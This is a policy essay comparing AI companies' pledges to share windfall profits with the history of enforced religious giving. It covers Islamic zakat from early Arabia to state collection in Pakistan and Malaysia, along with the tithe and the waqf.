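# What Enforced Religious Giving Teaches About Binding AI Developers to Share Windfall Benefits

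## What it takes to make a promise to share AI profits binding

Several leading artificial intelligence companies have promised to share part of their future wealth with the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholder approval. The same year, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would belong to citizens and pay them its investment returns. The plans respond to a worry that AI could make a few firms and their owners extremely rich while many other people lose their work. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, reported that the companies had not settled how the schemes would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries.

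Religious communities have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a thousand years. The Islamic zakat, the Christian tithe and the waqf, an Islamic endowment, were all attempts to make the rich share wealth by rule instead of goodwill. All three stayed binding in some places. In others they lost their force, often because powerful people came to control the payment, the money or the rules. Their history is evidence about what keeps a duty to give binding when the people who owe it would rather not pay.

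### A debt that falls due when the debtor is strongest

The profits at issue are windfalls, which O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, described as profits so large that a company could earn them only through a transformative advance in AI. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, set the threshold at roughly 1% of the world's economic output in annual profits. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06%, so the threshold is roughly seventeen times Apple's share.

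A windfall pledge is any promise, legally binding or not, by an AI company or its owners to give away part of a windfall. The best-known design is the Windfall Clause, a 2020 proposal that AI companies sign a contract, before any windfall exists, to donate a rising share of extreme profits.

Such a pledge is of little use unless it is a credible commitment, meaning a promise others can rely on because breaking it is either impossible or worse for the promiser than keeping it. For example, a tenant promises to leave the flat clean, and the landlord holds a month's rent as a deposit. Because cleaning costs less than losing the deposit, the landlord can rely on the promise without knowing anything about the tenant's character.

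Windfall pledges are hard to secure in this way, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company sees a 1% chance of earning $1 trillion and promises to give away half. When it signs, the promise costs it $5 billion on average, ignoring the delay. If the profits arrive, the promise costs $500 billion. Suppose also that if the company refused to pay, a court would have a 90% chance of ruling against it and would order it to pay only the sum already due. Refusing would then save $50 billion on average. A company that cared only about money would refuse unless it expected to lose more than that from legal costs, penalties, lost customers and political anger. With a $1 million pledge and the same court, refusing would save $100,000 on average, and a week of bad press could cost the company more than that. So a court that is good enough for ordinary debts may be too weak to enforce a windfall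 pledge, unless the cost of breach grows with the debt.

Assuming a nine-in-ten chance of enforcement in court is also generous. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company that owed money under the Windfall Clause would by definition be one of the most powerful actors in the world. They say it might use that power to defeat legal challenges, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten lawmakers, judges and witnesses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) treats this as the largest threat to the proposal's credibility, because rival companies will also want to know that the winner will pay.

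Economists found the same problem when studying governments. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining that year's economics prize, described a ruling elite that promises reforms that would leave society better off. People often have good reason to doubt the promise, because the elite can gain by breaking it once the pressure on it has passed.

Signing early is a partial answer. The promise costs little while a windfall is remote, and a company that can clearly see enormous profits ahead is much less likely to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the benefits of signing, such as goodwill among customers and employees, begin at once, whereas the costs come later if they come at all. This timing encourages companies to sign but makes payment less certain. By the time the money is due, the company has already enjoyed years of goodwill, and only the part of it that the company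 could still lose gives it a reason to pay. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* raises the related objection that the Windfall Clause takes effect only after AI has concentrated wealth to an extreme degree.

Companies may still keep their word, but their conduct while sharing costs them little is weak evidence about what they will do when it costs them a lot. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), saying that the real test comes if public benefit starts to cost something. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public in an offering that closed in November 2026 (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026), so it now has many more owners with an interest in whether it keeps its word.

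### Money collected and money moved

A scheme to share AI profits can fail even if the company pays every dollar it promised. One way is elite capture, in which a scheme meant to serve others ends up benefiting people with wealth, office or influence. For example, the trustees of a scholarship fund for poor pupils might award every scholarship to their own nephews. The fund's accounts would balance, but the poor pupils would get nothing.

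Elite capture is one reason to ask about a scheme's redistributive force (how much wealth it moves from richer to poorer people) and not just how much it collects. If ten colleagues on the same salary each put $10 into a lunch fund and take out a $10 lunch, the fund collects $100 and redistributes nothing. If two of the ten are better paid and put in $50 each, and everyone gets a $10 lunch, the fund collects the same $100 but moves $80 of it to the other eight.

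A contribution can also do little to redistribute wealth, even if no one diverts any money, when it is calculated on the wrong base, meaning the wealth, income or profit to which the percentage applies. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several ways of taxing an economy transformed by advanced AI. In its models, a tax on capital or computing power that funds a universal basic income lowers inequality. Of the policies compared, a tax on AI software, such as one on the units of text a model processes, does the least to reduce inequality. Software is abundant in those models and its share of economic output is likely to shrink, so the tax falls on something that brings its owners less and less. These results are theoretical and depend on what the models assume is scarce. But the choice of base matters for any pledge, and no one can judge how much a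 high percentage would redistribute without knowing what it is a percentage of.

### Zakat, tithe and waqf

Zakat is the yearly contribution that Islam requires of Muslims whose wealth exceeds a threshold, the nisab. The usual rate on money and trade goods is 2.5%, and the Quran lists the groups who may receive zakat, starting with the poor. In *Zakat*, Kuran (2020) describes the original institution as a predictable, fixed and mildly progressive tax.

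The tithe was a tenth of produce or income that people owed to a church. In medieval Europe it applied mainly to farm produce, and both church courts and secular rulers backed its collection. It was supposed to support the clergy, church buildings and the poor.

A waqf is an endowment under Islamic law. The founder permanently sets aside property, such as a row of shops whose rents pay for a school, and a trustee, the mutawalli, manages it for the purposes the founder named. Founding a waqf was voluntary, but the founder was not supposed to be able to take the property back afterward.

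### Three meanings of "enforced"

People call all of these enforced giving, and the word covers three separate things.

Enforcement can mean that someone compels payment. A parking fine is enforced in this sense. The driver has to pay, though the council may spend the money however it likes and may double the fine next year.

Many corporate promises have no legal force. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but ABC News notes that the words were not legally binding. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed commitments at the White House in September 2026. Those commitments concern safety rather than money, but "morally binding" also fairly describes most windfall pledges.

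*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that firms will share profits unless they are compelled to. In its model, firms that replace workers with AI reduce the income people have to spend on the firms' products. A firm that shares profits with workers gets some of that spending back, but so do its competitors. If there are N equal firms and workers spend a fraction λ of the shared money in the industry, a firm that gives away one dollar recovers λ/N dollars. With ten firms and workers who spend half, that is five cents. With two or more firms, the figure is always below a dollar, so in the model no firm shares by choice and only a mandate has any effect. The calculation leaves out the goodwill, cheaper recruitment and protection from hostile politicians that O'Keefe and colleagues think might persuade a company to sign. Those benefits might persuade a company to make a promise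 that would cost it little, but it is much more doubtful that they could outweigh $500 billion.

"Enforced" can also mean that the money must go to its stated purpose. A donor may freely choose to leave money to a hospital, but the hospital's trustees may not spend it on themselves, and someone can stop them if they do. This is the protection that matters against elite capture. Compelling payment doesn't provide it, because a ruler whose spending is unrestricted can collect a tax for the poor and use it to buy cannon.

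The last sense is that the payer cannot change the rule. Borrowers with a fixed-rate mortgage have this protection against their bank, while borrowers with a variable rate may be paying the same amount today without it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989), a study of seventeenth-century England, made this point about kings. Rules that a sovereign can easily revise have different effects from identical rules that he cannot, because people act on what they expect him to do next. If they think he will alter property rights to suit himself, they invest less, even in a year when he alters nothing. With AI profits, the company or its controlling owners are in the sovereign's position, and people who would plan their lives around the money have to guess whether the rule will change.

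However, a fixed list of good causes written today may bind trustees in fifty years to causes that no longer exist. So it is often more useful to let someone other than the payer change the rules.

### Five questions for every scheme

The same five questions apply to a medieval tithe and to a share pledge by an AI company.

1. Who must pay? A duty may cover everyone above a threshold or only those who volunteer. If it covers only volunteers, the companies that stay out keep more of their profits and may attract more investment for that reason. The answer also has to settle who counts as the payer, since a company could otherwise book its profits in a subsidiary that never promised anything.

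2. Can others see the base? A neighbour can count the sheaves in a field. A company's profit is a figure that its own accountants produce, under rules that leave room for judgment, and nobody outside can check a payment of 10% without knowing what the whole was. O’Keefe and colleagues put easy verification among the main requirements for a Windfall Clause.

3. Who controls the money after payment? A donor who still picks the recipients has given up the right to spend the money on himself, which is something, but he keeps a good deal of the influence that comes with it. If he hands it to a trustee, the question moves to who appoints the trustee.

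4. Who can take a breach to court? The legal right to bring such a case is called standing. A promise to "humanity" sounds generous and may leave no particular person with standing to enforce it. The Windfall Clause deals with this by making the promise a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and so would have its own claim to it. That works only as long as the distributor is willing to sue and can afford to.

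5. Who can change the rules? If the payer can amend the pledge, good answers to the other four questions last only until the payer decides otherwise. PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, summarising North and Weingast's article, accordingly gives as much weight to how rules are enforced and amended as to the rules themselves.

The text of a pledge usually shows who has to pay. It is harder to find out who can change the rules in practice, which may require examining voting rights, appointments and how courts usually rule. Sometimes nobody knows until the payer tries to change the rules.

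### Why religious giving is a useful comparison

No company has made a windfall pledge and then earned a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues searched for a firm whose profits had ever passed 1% of world output and found none, so any evidence on whether such pledges hold has to come from elsewhere.

Zakat, tithes and waqfs have left centuries of records, which show how later generations treated rules they had not made. Many of the payers were rich, and some were the landlords, officials and rulers on whom enforcement depended. A company that has become stronger than the court meant to enforce its promise would be in a similar position. The beneficiaries were often as vaguely defined as those of the AI pledges, and neither "the poor" nor "humanity" can easily hire a lawyer. Ordinary taxation is a poorer comparison because a tax normally has a state behind it that is stronger than any one taxpayer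 and wants the revenue for itself.

The comparison has limits as well, and they get their own test once the historical cases and the company pledges are side by side.

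## Early zakat: how a fixed tax for the poor became a private duty

Zakat began as a public levy in seventh-century Arabia. Officials counted herds and harvests, took a fixed share and spent it on purposes listed in the Quran. Within a few centuries, most Muslim rulers relied on other taxes and had left zakat to local communities and the conscience of the rich. Muslims continued to pay it, but in most places officials no longer checked the amount, and zakat no longer limited what a ruler could take.

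### What a household owed

Jurists, the scholars who worked out Islamic law, set a separate nisab for each kind of wealth. They disagreed about details, but the main rules looked like this:

| Wealth | Nisab | Amount due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold or silver | 20 gold dinars or 200 silver dirhams | 2.5% a year |
| Trade goods | Goods worth as much as the threshold for money | 2.5% a year |
| Sheep and goats | 40 animals | One animal up to 120, two up to 200, then about one per hundred |
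| Cattle | 30 animals | One calf; from 40 animals, one three-year-old cow |
| Camels | 5 animals | One sheep for every five camels; from 25 camels, one young she-camel |
| Crops watered by rain or streams | Five camel-loads | 10% of the harvest |
| Crops watered by hand | Five camel-loads | 5% of the harvest |

Zakat was due on money, trade goods and animals only after the owner had held them for a full year, while zakat on crops was due at harvest. Owners could exclude whatever their household needed to live on, and most jurists exempted horses.

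Suppose a household has silver and cloth for sale worth 1,600 dirhams, a flock of 100 sheep and a harvest of ten camel-loads of rain-watered wheat. It owes 2.5% of the value of the silver and cloth, or 40 dirhams, plus one sheep and one camel-load of wheat. Five camel-loads of grain were worth about 200 dirhams in Muhammad's time, so the wheat it owes is worth about 40 dirhams. If a sheep costs 5 dirhams, the whole payment is worth about 85.

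Kuran describes zakat as mildly progressive, which fits the thresholds that spared the poor better than it fits the schedule for sheep. Owners of 40 sheep and owners of 120 each gave up one sheep, which was 2.5% of the smaller flock but about 0.8% of the larger. How much zakat redistributed therefore depended heavily on who received the money.

Verse 9:60 of the Quran lists eight permitted uses of alms. In the translation given in *Poverty and Economics in the Qur'an* (Bonner, 2005), alms may go to the destitute, the poor, those who administer the alms, those whose hearts are to be reconciled, slaves, debtors, fighting for the sake of God, and travellers. Later accounts identify those whose hearts are to be reconciled as former opponents whom Muhammad won over with presents. Interpreters took "slaves" to mean those buying their own freedom.

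The list does not include the ruler. Another verse reserves a fifth of the spoils of war for a group of recipients that includes God and the Messenger, but the alms verse names neither. A caliph who built a palace with zakat money was therefore breaking a written rule. But the alms verse sets no proportions, and it allows payments to both collectors and soldiers. A ruler who spent nine-tenths of the money on his army and tax officials could still have cited it in his defence, although some later jurists wanted every group to get a share.

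### Collectors and a war

*Fiqh 3.1*, a manual of Islamic law on the International Islamic University Malaysia's website, gives the traditional account of how the levy began. In Mecca, Muhammad's followers decided for themselves how much to give. The kinds of taxable wealth and the amounts became fixed in the second year after the community moved to Medina in 622. Other scholars date the compulsory levy to the ninth year, shortly before Muhammad's death.

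The Quran gives neither the rates nor the nisab. Bonner finds no passage that protects a core of wealth from charity, and attributes the threshold to later legal writing and to hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did. Tradition credits the rules on rates to a document by Umar, the second caliph. The Quran also doesn't clearly separate compulsory from voluntary giving, and even the verse listing the eight uses contains the word that later meant voluntary alms. But Bonner takes that verse as clear evidence of an organised system because it provides for administrators.

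When Muhammad died in 632, some Arabian tribes refused to send zakat to Medina. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, went to war with them. Alim's *Hadith Subject Index* includes the report that jurists cited to justify fighting people who could pay but refused. In it, Muhammad says he was ordered to fight people until they profess the faith, pray and pay zakat, after which "their lives and properties will be safe". According to tradition, Umar objected to attacking people who called themselves Muslims, and Abu Bakr replied that he would fight anyone who separated prayer from zakat. His armies won, and zakat became a basic duty of every Muslim.

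War is the strongest form of enforcement, but it is hard to tell how much this one had to do with the poor. Bonner writes that zakat caused the revolt "or provided a pretext for" it. Most of the tribes had joined the Muslim community only recently, and paying zakat was how they acknowledged Medina's authority. Refusing to pay was a form of secession, so Abu Bakr would have had reasons to fight over any tribute. His successors had richer sources of revenue and faced no comparable revolt over zakat, so they had much less reason to press for payment.

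The accounts are also late. Few written records survive from seventh-century Arabia apart from the Quran, and Bonner dates the narrative sources to the eighth century at the earliest. He warns that they often reveal more about the piety and quarrels of, say, ninth-century Baghdad than about Muhammad's Medina. The sources contain little about zakat until shortly before the war, which is odd if the tax had been collected for years. The war is not in doubt, but later jurists who wanted a precedent may well have written the speeches.

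### Wealth that officials could count

Most jurists came to divide taxable property into visible and hidden wealth. Visible wealth was what a collector could see and count, chiefly crops and herds. Hidden wealth was mainly gold, silver and trade goods. Officials had the right to collect zakat on visible wealth, while owners usually assessed their own hidden wealth and gave the zakat directly to people they chose.

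According to the traditional explanation in Alim's *Who Distributes Zakah?*, Muhammad and the first two caliphs collected zakat on both kinds of wealth, as did Uthman, the third caliph (644 to 656), at first. Uthman then saw that hidden wealth had become enormous, that pursuing it embarrassed the community and that inspecting it harmed the owners, so he left payment on it to their discretion.

The story is plausible, since a collector would have had to search a family's house to learn how much silver it had. But the economist Monzer Kahf, writing for IslamOnline, points out that the terms "visible" and "hidden" appear neither in the Quran nor in Muhammad's recorded practice. Jurists coined them while discussing how to collect zakat. The account of Uthman's decision therefore uses the language of a later debate, and it was useful to jurists who wanted to keep officials out of merchants' storerooms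 because it showed a caliph agreeing with them.

Jurists disagreed about whether owners could distribute the zakat on hidden wealth themselves. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi, whom IslamQA quotes, reported a consensus that they could. But jurists of the Maliki school, which was dominant in North and West Africa, treated almost all taxable property as visible, and wanted owners to give even the zakat on hidden wealth to the ruler if he was just. Since many of them thought their own rulers unjust, this condition could justify much private giving.

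The division favoured merchants. In the household above, officials could count the wheat and the sheep, so they could be sure of 45 of the 85 dirhams. The other 40 depended on the family's honesty. A merchant with the same total wealth, 2,500 dirhams, all in coin and cloth, would owe 62.5 dirhams, and the whole amount would depend on his honesty.

The rates did not clearly favor merchants. A trader who earned 10% a year on his capital and paid 2.5% of that capital gave up a quarter of his profit, which could be a heavier burden than a tenth of a harvest. His advantage was that he assessed his own wealth and chose who received the money, so he could give it to people whose loyalty was useful to him. The farmer usually lost that influence once the collector took the grain.

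Customs posts still taxed merchants' goods on the road, where they were easy to see. Hanafi jurists set the rate at 2.5% for Muslim traders, 5% for the state's non-Muslim subjects and 10% for foreigners. Coin and cloth kept in storage were much less likely to be taxed.

### Ways around the rule

Even an owner who kept to the letter of the law could avoid paying. Zakat was due on money only after the same person had owned it for a full year. A man with 10,000 dirhams, who would owe 250, could give the money to his wife in the eleventh month. A new year then began, and she could give it back before that year ended. If they repeated this, neither would ever own the money long enough to owe anything. He could also spend it on something exempt, such as horses, just before the year ended.

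Because the tax rose in steps, herders could reduce what they owed by combining or splitting their flocks. Three brothers with 40 sheep each owed three animals between them, but only one if they combined the sheep into a flock of 120 before the collector came. Two partners who held 202 sheep as a single flock owed three animals, and could reduce that to two by dividing the flock in half.

Jurists knew these tricks. The *Muwatta*, a law book by the eighth-century jurist Malik ibn Anas, forbids people to merge or divide flocks to pay less. Kuran notes another rule, under which an owner who made a transfer just before the due date to avoid zakat still owed it.

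A rule like that depends on someone finding out why the owner made the transfer. Collectors could at least ask neighbours whose the sheep were, but nobody was checking silver, so the anti-avoidance rule relied on the conscience of the same owner who was trying to avoid the tax.

The threat of punishment after death remained. Of the 32 Quranic verses that mention zakat, Kuran counts 20 that warn of punishment for not paying. *Revival of Religious Learnings*, which the theologian al-Ghazali wrote around 1100, repeats a warning that hoarders will be branded so deeply that the marks come out through their sides. He explains the rules of zakat at length to an individual giver but does not discuss what role the state should have in collecting it. By that time, it seems, a scholar could treat zakat as a matter between the giver, the recipient and God.

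### Kuran's missed opportunity

Kuran thinks zakat could have led to a quite different outcome. The 2020 article gives the full argument, and *Unshackled States, Shallow Economic Governance* (2023), a chapter of Kuran's later book, summarizes it.

It starts from the danger that an ancient ruler could take as much of anyone's property as he liked, whenever he liked. Zakat's rates were fixed, and low for the time. Someone with 1,000 dirhams knew in advance that he would owe 25. The list of permitted uses also limited how the ruler could spend the money.

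Paying zakat also let an owner claim that the rest of his wealth was rightfully his. The report that jurists used to justify Abu Bakr's war similarly guarantees the safety of property to people who pray and pay zakat.

So zakat implied both private property rights and limits on government. Kuran suggests that later generations could have turned these into general principles, for example that no ruler may tax beyond known rates or spend beyond known purposes, and built political checks on them. Powell (2009), in *Zakat*, draws on Islamic legal writing to reach the related conclusion that government's role might have to be limited if zakat is the main source of public money.

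Kuran gives two main reasons why this did not happen. First, the Quran specifies zakat as it applied in seventh-century Arabia but does not spell out the principles of government behind it, so a ruler could tax things that zakat had never covered without openly contradicting the text. Second, zakat left out major sources of wealth in the lands that Muslim armies soon conquered, which gave rulers good reason to tax them.

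The richest of these sources was farmland in Iraq and Syria, owned mostly by non-Muslims. Muslim rulers charged the owners a land tax, the kharaj, and a poll tax, the jizya. This worked until many of the owners converted to Islam. Many converts argued that they now owed only zakat, which would have meant that each conversion reduced the treasury's revenue. In the eighth century, the caliphs solved the problem by attaching the kharaj to the land instead of to the owner's religion. Under a reform by the caliph al-Mahdi, who ruled from 775 to 785, the tax took 40 to 50% of the harvest, while zakat would have taken 10% of rain-watered wheat.

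Once rulers could raise that much, they had little reason to collect zakat, which brought in less, at rates they could not easily change, for purposes someone else had chosen. In Kuran's account, they had by then set precedents for arbitrary taxation, and they essentially stopped enforcing zakat, which became a minor form of local poor relief. Rulers also blurred the difference between zakat and the newer taxes. The word for zakat on crops, *ushr*, or "tenth", came to cover ordinary tolls on trade as well, and rulers could spend money collected under that name as they wished.

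The poor had no good way to object. Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist who wrote a standard work on government, listed providing for the army among the ruler's central duties. He held that people entitled to zakat could claim a share only if there was money in the fund, so a ruler who collected none owed them nothing.

Kuran's explanation of why rulers turned to other taxes is convincing. His claim of a lost opportunity is harder to assess because it depends on what would have happened if Muslims had read zakat differently. Clearer principles in the text might not have been enough to restrain rulers. In North and Weingast's account of England, a parliament was ready to resist a king who changed the rules. Zakat payers had no comparable assembly, and no court that could reliably make a caliph refund an unlawful tax. The rules were also less fixed at the start than Kuran's argument requires.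 Umar is supposed to have extended zakat to merchants' stock and to horses. If so, a caliph could change the tax base early on, and the later rigidity came from jurists, who had no power over the treasury.

Still, the fixed rates had some political effect. For centuries, scholars used them to accuse rulers of taxing Muslims unlawfully, and in several regions the criticism grew into rebellion. In the early nineteenth century the scholar Usman dan Fodio led one such rebellion in what is now northern Nigeria and founded the Sokoto Caliphate, one of the few West African states that seriously tried to run an Islamic tax system. His son and successor, Muhammad Bello, nevertheless wrote that the best use of state funds was to pay the warriors.

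### Failure, success or a tax that never fitted a state

Zakat's survival is the best argument against the assumption, made so far in this section, that it lost something when it became private. Rulers who had never controlled the payment could not divert it, and the duty did not collapse when dynasties fell. In sixteenth-century Morocco, Sufi religious communities took over the collection while rival claimants fought over the throne. In West Africa, Muslim scholars ran settlements where relatives and tenants paid them zakat and they gave alms to those in need, even when the surrounding kingdom had no such system.

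After fourteen centuries, people still feel bound to pay zakat, even though most places have no collector, and the duty has outlasted nearly every tax that replaced it. *Between God, the People, and the State* (Gallien, Javed and van den Boogaard, 2023) found that people in three countries see zakat as a kind of informal tax that lies outside the state.

But a duty can last without redistributing much wealth. No one kept accounts of private zakat, so it is impossible to know what share of the sum due the rich paid or how much of it reached poor people outside their own circle. Paying 25 dirhams can purify the giver without making his neighbours any less poor, and El-Gamal (2019), in *Zakāt, Wealth Tax and Extreme Inequality*, complains that modern jurists concentrate on this purification and ignore zakat's other purpose, reducing inequality.

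El-Gamal's evidence for the second purpose includes verse 59:7 of the Quran, which warns against letting wealth circulate only among the rich. But according to Bonner, the classical interpreters connected the verse with captured property or taxes on non-Muslims, and none of them took it to be about alms. That weakens the claim that early Muslims saw zakat itself as a tool against inequality, but doesn't refute it, because Bonner also puts the poor at the centre of the Quran's economic teaching and finds in it a general demand that wealth flow downward.

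One can also argue that zakat was never suited to a state. Muhammad's followers numbered about 80 in Mecca and about 1,500 soon after the move to Medina. In a group that size, people know who has a large flock and who is hungry, and the head of the community can supervise the collection himself. An empire has to pay for an army, a court and an administration across thousands of miles, and a small levy with most of its uses reserved for people in need could not cover that. On this view, rulers turned to land taxes out of necessity, and zakat then went back to the kind of community it was made for.

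The tax history fits this view well, because large Muslim states almost always relied on land taxes, tolls or booty. The survival of zakat in the West African settlements also fits, though written records from that region are scarce. The view is weaker as a reply to Kuran, who agrees that the details suited Arabia and regrets the loss of the principle behind them. A state that needed more money than zakat could provide might still have raised it at published rates for stated purposes, but no group of taxpayers was strong enough to give the state a reason to accept those limits. Rich families found other protection instead, and Kuran interprets the spread of the waqf from the eighth century as a response to the state's abandonment of zakat.

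Zakat returned to Middle Eastern politics in the 1930s, when Islamist movements took it up as part of a distinctly Islamic economy. In *Islamism's Missed Opportunities to Promote Liberalism*, Kuran (2023) objects that they revived it only as poor relief and dropped its older role in public finance and the protection of property. Some governments have since made payment compulsory again.

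## Zakat collected by modern states: Pakistan and Malaysia

Pakistan and Malaysia are among the few countries where a state again collects zakat. *Collecting, Resisting, and Paying Corporatised Zakat in Contemporary Malaysia* (2019) counts six Muslim countries that centralise collection. Pakistan deducts zakat directly from savings accounts. Malaysia's states first relied on rice farmers to hand over part of their harvest, and later collected zakat on salaries too. In both countries, people who were willing to give zakat privately made some effort to avoid giving it to the government.

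### Pakistan's bank deduction

General Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, made zakat compulsory with the Zakat and Ushr Ordinance of 1980. On the first day of Ramadan, banks stop serving customers, deduct 2.5% of each savings balance above the nisab, and pay it into a government account. Foreign banks in Pakistan have to do the same (The World, 2016). Current accounts, which earn no return, are exempt. The ordinance also covered ushr, the zakat on crops, which Pakistan set at 5% of farm output.

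Deduction at source let officials collect zakat on money that medieval jurists had classed as hidden wealth, because banks already record every balance. But the method works only for wealth kept in banks. Pakistanis still assess the zakat on their own gold and silver, and *Islam and Mammon* (Kuran, 2004) cites an internal government document that called the resulting payments negligible. According to the State Bank of Pakistan, the central bank, people voluntarily paid only 2 million of the 1,662 million rupees that the zakat fund received in the 1986–87 financial year.

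The ordinance also reversed the old imbalance between merchants and farmers, because zakat was now easy to collect on savings and mostly went uncollected on crops. Agriculture supplied 8% of receipts in 1987–88, which Kuran attributes partly to the difficulty of making rich and powerful landlords pay. Total receipts that year were 0.35% of GDP.

The nisab follows the price of about 612 grams of silver, and the government announces it only two or three days before the deduction. *Deduction of Zakat at Source* (2025), from Pakistan's Ministry of Poverty Alleviation and Social Safety, set it at 179,689 rupees. The ministry's 2026 notice raised it to 503,529 rupees. Someone with 400,000 rupees in a savings account in both years would have owed 10,000 rupees in 2025 and nothing in 2026 because silver had become more expensive, even though the needs of the poor had not changed.

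### How savers got out of it

Pakistan's Shia minority objected to paying zakat to a Sunni-dominated government. After street protests by Shia, the government amended the law so that members of minority sects could opt out by giving their bank a sworn statement of their beliefs. Kuran reports that a small number of Sunnis then passed as Shia to avoid the deduction.

Other savers could empty their accounts for a few days. A banker told the newspaper Dawn that 12 to 15 billion rupees used to leave the banks on the eve of Ramadan, and that most of it came back within a couple of weeks. The zakat on that sum would have been 300 to 375 million rupees. But this is one banker's recollection, and some of the money was probably for shopping. Dawn's *The dynamics of pre-Eid withdrawals have evolved* describes households and companies withdrawing money for Ramadan expenses. The price of silver could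 help separate the two motives, because it determines the threshold for owing zakat but has no obvious effect on holiday spending. If people withdraw more in years when the threshold is low, avoidance is the more likely reason for the difference.

The Supreme Court later extended the exemption to Sunnis, who could now file an affidavit instead of queuing to withdraw their cash. Savings accounts alone had brought in 1.767 billion rupees in 1993–94, according to the State Bank. In 2011, savings and fixed deposits together brought in little more than 1 billion, Dawn reported, although prices had risen several times over. Those accounts held 320 billion rupees, so the government collected about 0.3% of the balance, compared with the 8 billion it would have collected at the full 2.5% rate. Some of the gap is legitimate, since small balances fall below the nisab, and some savers had moved to current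 accounts.

Zakat is still compulsory in law, but a saver who files an affidavit on time owes the state nothing. Dawn noted that the affidavit was due a month before Ramadan and that many account holders had missed the deadline the previous year. A writer for The World complained that savvy customers avoided the deduction and that it took money from people with the least to give. In 2026, a financial expert told The News, in *Experts push for automation to keep banks open*, that most Pakistanis kept current accounts and that many of those with savings submitted affidavits.

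One saver who kept his money away from the deduction told Dawn that he preferred to distribute it himself because he then knew it reached deserving people. There is no record of how many others gave away what they kept from the deduction. Kuran cites a 1978 survey of educated, middle-class Muslims in Karachi, conducted before the ordinance, when paying zakat was voluntary. Almost everyone surveyed had heard of zakat, but fewer than a quarter paid it regularly. So it would be rash to assume that all the money withheld from the government went to the poor.

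### Who received Pakistan's zakat

Thousands of local committees listed the people who should get help. The government divided the money among the committees roughly by population, so poorer communities generally received more than they had paid in. In theory, this was more redistributive than private giving, which tends to go to the giver's relatives, neighbours and employees.

The grants were too small to live on. Between 1980 and 1988, 58% of the money went to subsistence allowances for people who could not work, such as widows, orphans and disabled people. Kuran reports that most recipients got between $4 and $8 a month, when a person needed about $22 to survive. About one million people, roughly a tenth of those below the poverty line, received something. After eight years, an official report found that the scheme had little visible effect on inequality and had not noticeably reduced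 the number of beggars.

The committees also gained a reputation for favouritism. Stories circulated of payments to supposed orphans whose parents were both alive, to supposedly poor women who wore rows of gold bracelets, and to people who had died. Kuran relies on rumours and newspaper reports for these stories, which cannot establish how much money went to the wrong people.

The official report tried to put a figure on the waste, estimating that the funds set aside for subsistence and rehabilitation should have been enough to give everyone below the poverty line around $8 a month. Kuran treats this figure with caution, and it doesn't fit the other numbers. If one million recipients were a tenth of the poor, paying all ten million $8 a month would have cost $960 million a year. Pakistan's GDP was just under $40 billion, so receipts of 0.35% of GDP came to about $135 million. Even perfectly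 honest committees would have had little more than $1 a month for each poor person. The scheme's effect on poverty was therefore bound to be small, and favouritism probably did more harm to its reputation than to that effect.

### Rice zakat in a Malaysian village

In Malaysia each state runs its own zakat system. The most detailed evidence of how people respond to an official collector comes from Kedah, a rice-growing state in the northwest, where the political scientist James Scott studied a village of seventy households. *Weapons of the Weak* gives the village the pseudonym Sedaka. Scott spent fourteen months there between 1978 and 1980, working alongside the villagers and writing down their conversations from memory. He spent most of his last two months asking them what he had got wrong.

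Until about 1960, villagers gave zakat voluntarily and locally. The state then took over and required farmers to register their land and yields with a collector, the *amil*, and to hand over a tenth of the harvest if it exceeded the nisab. Scott reports in *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* that farmers delivered, on average, less than a fifth of the grain the law required. Kuran, drawing on the same research, gives a figure of 15% for 1977 to 1979. At that rate, a farmer who harvested 100 sacks would have handed over one and a half sacks instead of ten.

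The new levy was so unpopular that Scott had little difficulty learning how people avoided it. Some smallholders and tenants never registered their fields. Other farmers declared less land or a smaller crop than they had, and some then delivered even less than they owed on the false declaration. They also gave the collector their worst rice, which might be damp, sprouting, or mixed with straw and stones, so a sack of the correct weight contained much less food than it should have.

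People evaded zakat quietly, and nobody rioted or signed a petition. Evasion achieved much the same result as open protest would have, without giving the authorities leaders to arrest, and only someone who compared harvests with receipts would have noticed it.

The evaders ran little risk. Scott (1987), in *Resistance without Protest and without Organization*, found that the authorities had charged only two villagers with non-payment in two decades, both from the opposition party. The collector was the local strongman of the ruling party, and its supporters were practically immune. Scott thinks the state could have extracted more by hiring inspectors, raising penalties and prosecuting thousands of people, but the ruling party needed rural Muslim votes. Many villagers also suspected the collector of keeping some rice for himself. Scott suggests they may have had an unspoken bargain with him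 to ignore his small thefts as long as he ignored their evasion.

### What the farmers objected to

The villagers' main complaint was that they got nothing back for the rice they handed over. Scott found that not one sack had returned to Sedaka for poor relief. The only villager who appears to have received official aid was a university student whose father was the zakat collector and one of the richest men in the village.

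The state's own accounts support the complaint. According to Kuran, Kedah's zakat office spent 53% of its 1970 receipts on "commendable measures", which generally meant religious education. Another 22% went to the collectors and the central administration, 6% to pilgrims and 2% to converts. The poor got 15%. If Sedaka's payment rate and this spending split both applied, 15 of every 100 sacks farmers owed would have reached the state, and about two would have gone to the poor. The split did not clearly break the Quran's rules on alms, which set no proportions.

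The farmers also thought the levy singled them out. Rice growers paid, while growers of rubber and coconuts, landlords who rented out their fields, shopkeepers, businessmen and officials did not. Villagers mentioned wealthy Chinese residents as well, most of whom were not Muslim and so did not owe zakat. In the neighbouring state of Perlis, rice growers supplied 93% of the zakat collected in 1985, and Kuran notes that most Malaysian rice growers lived below the poverty line.

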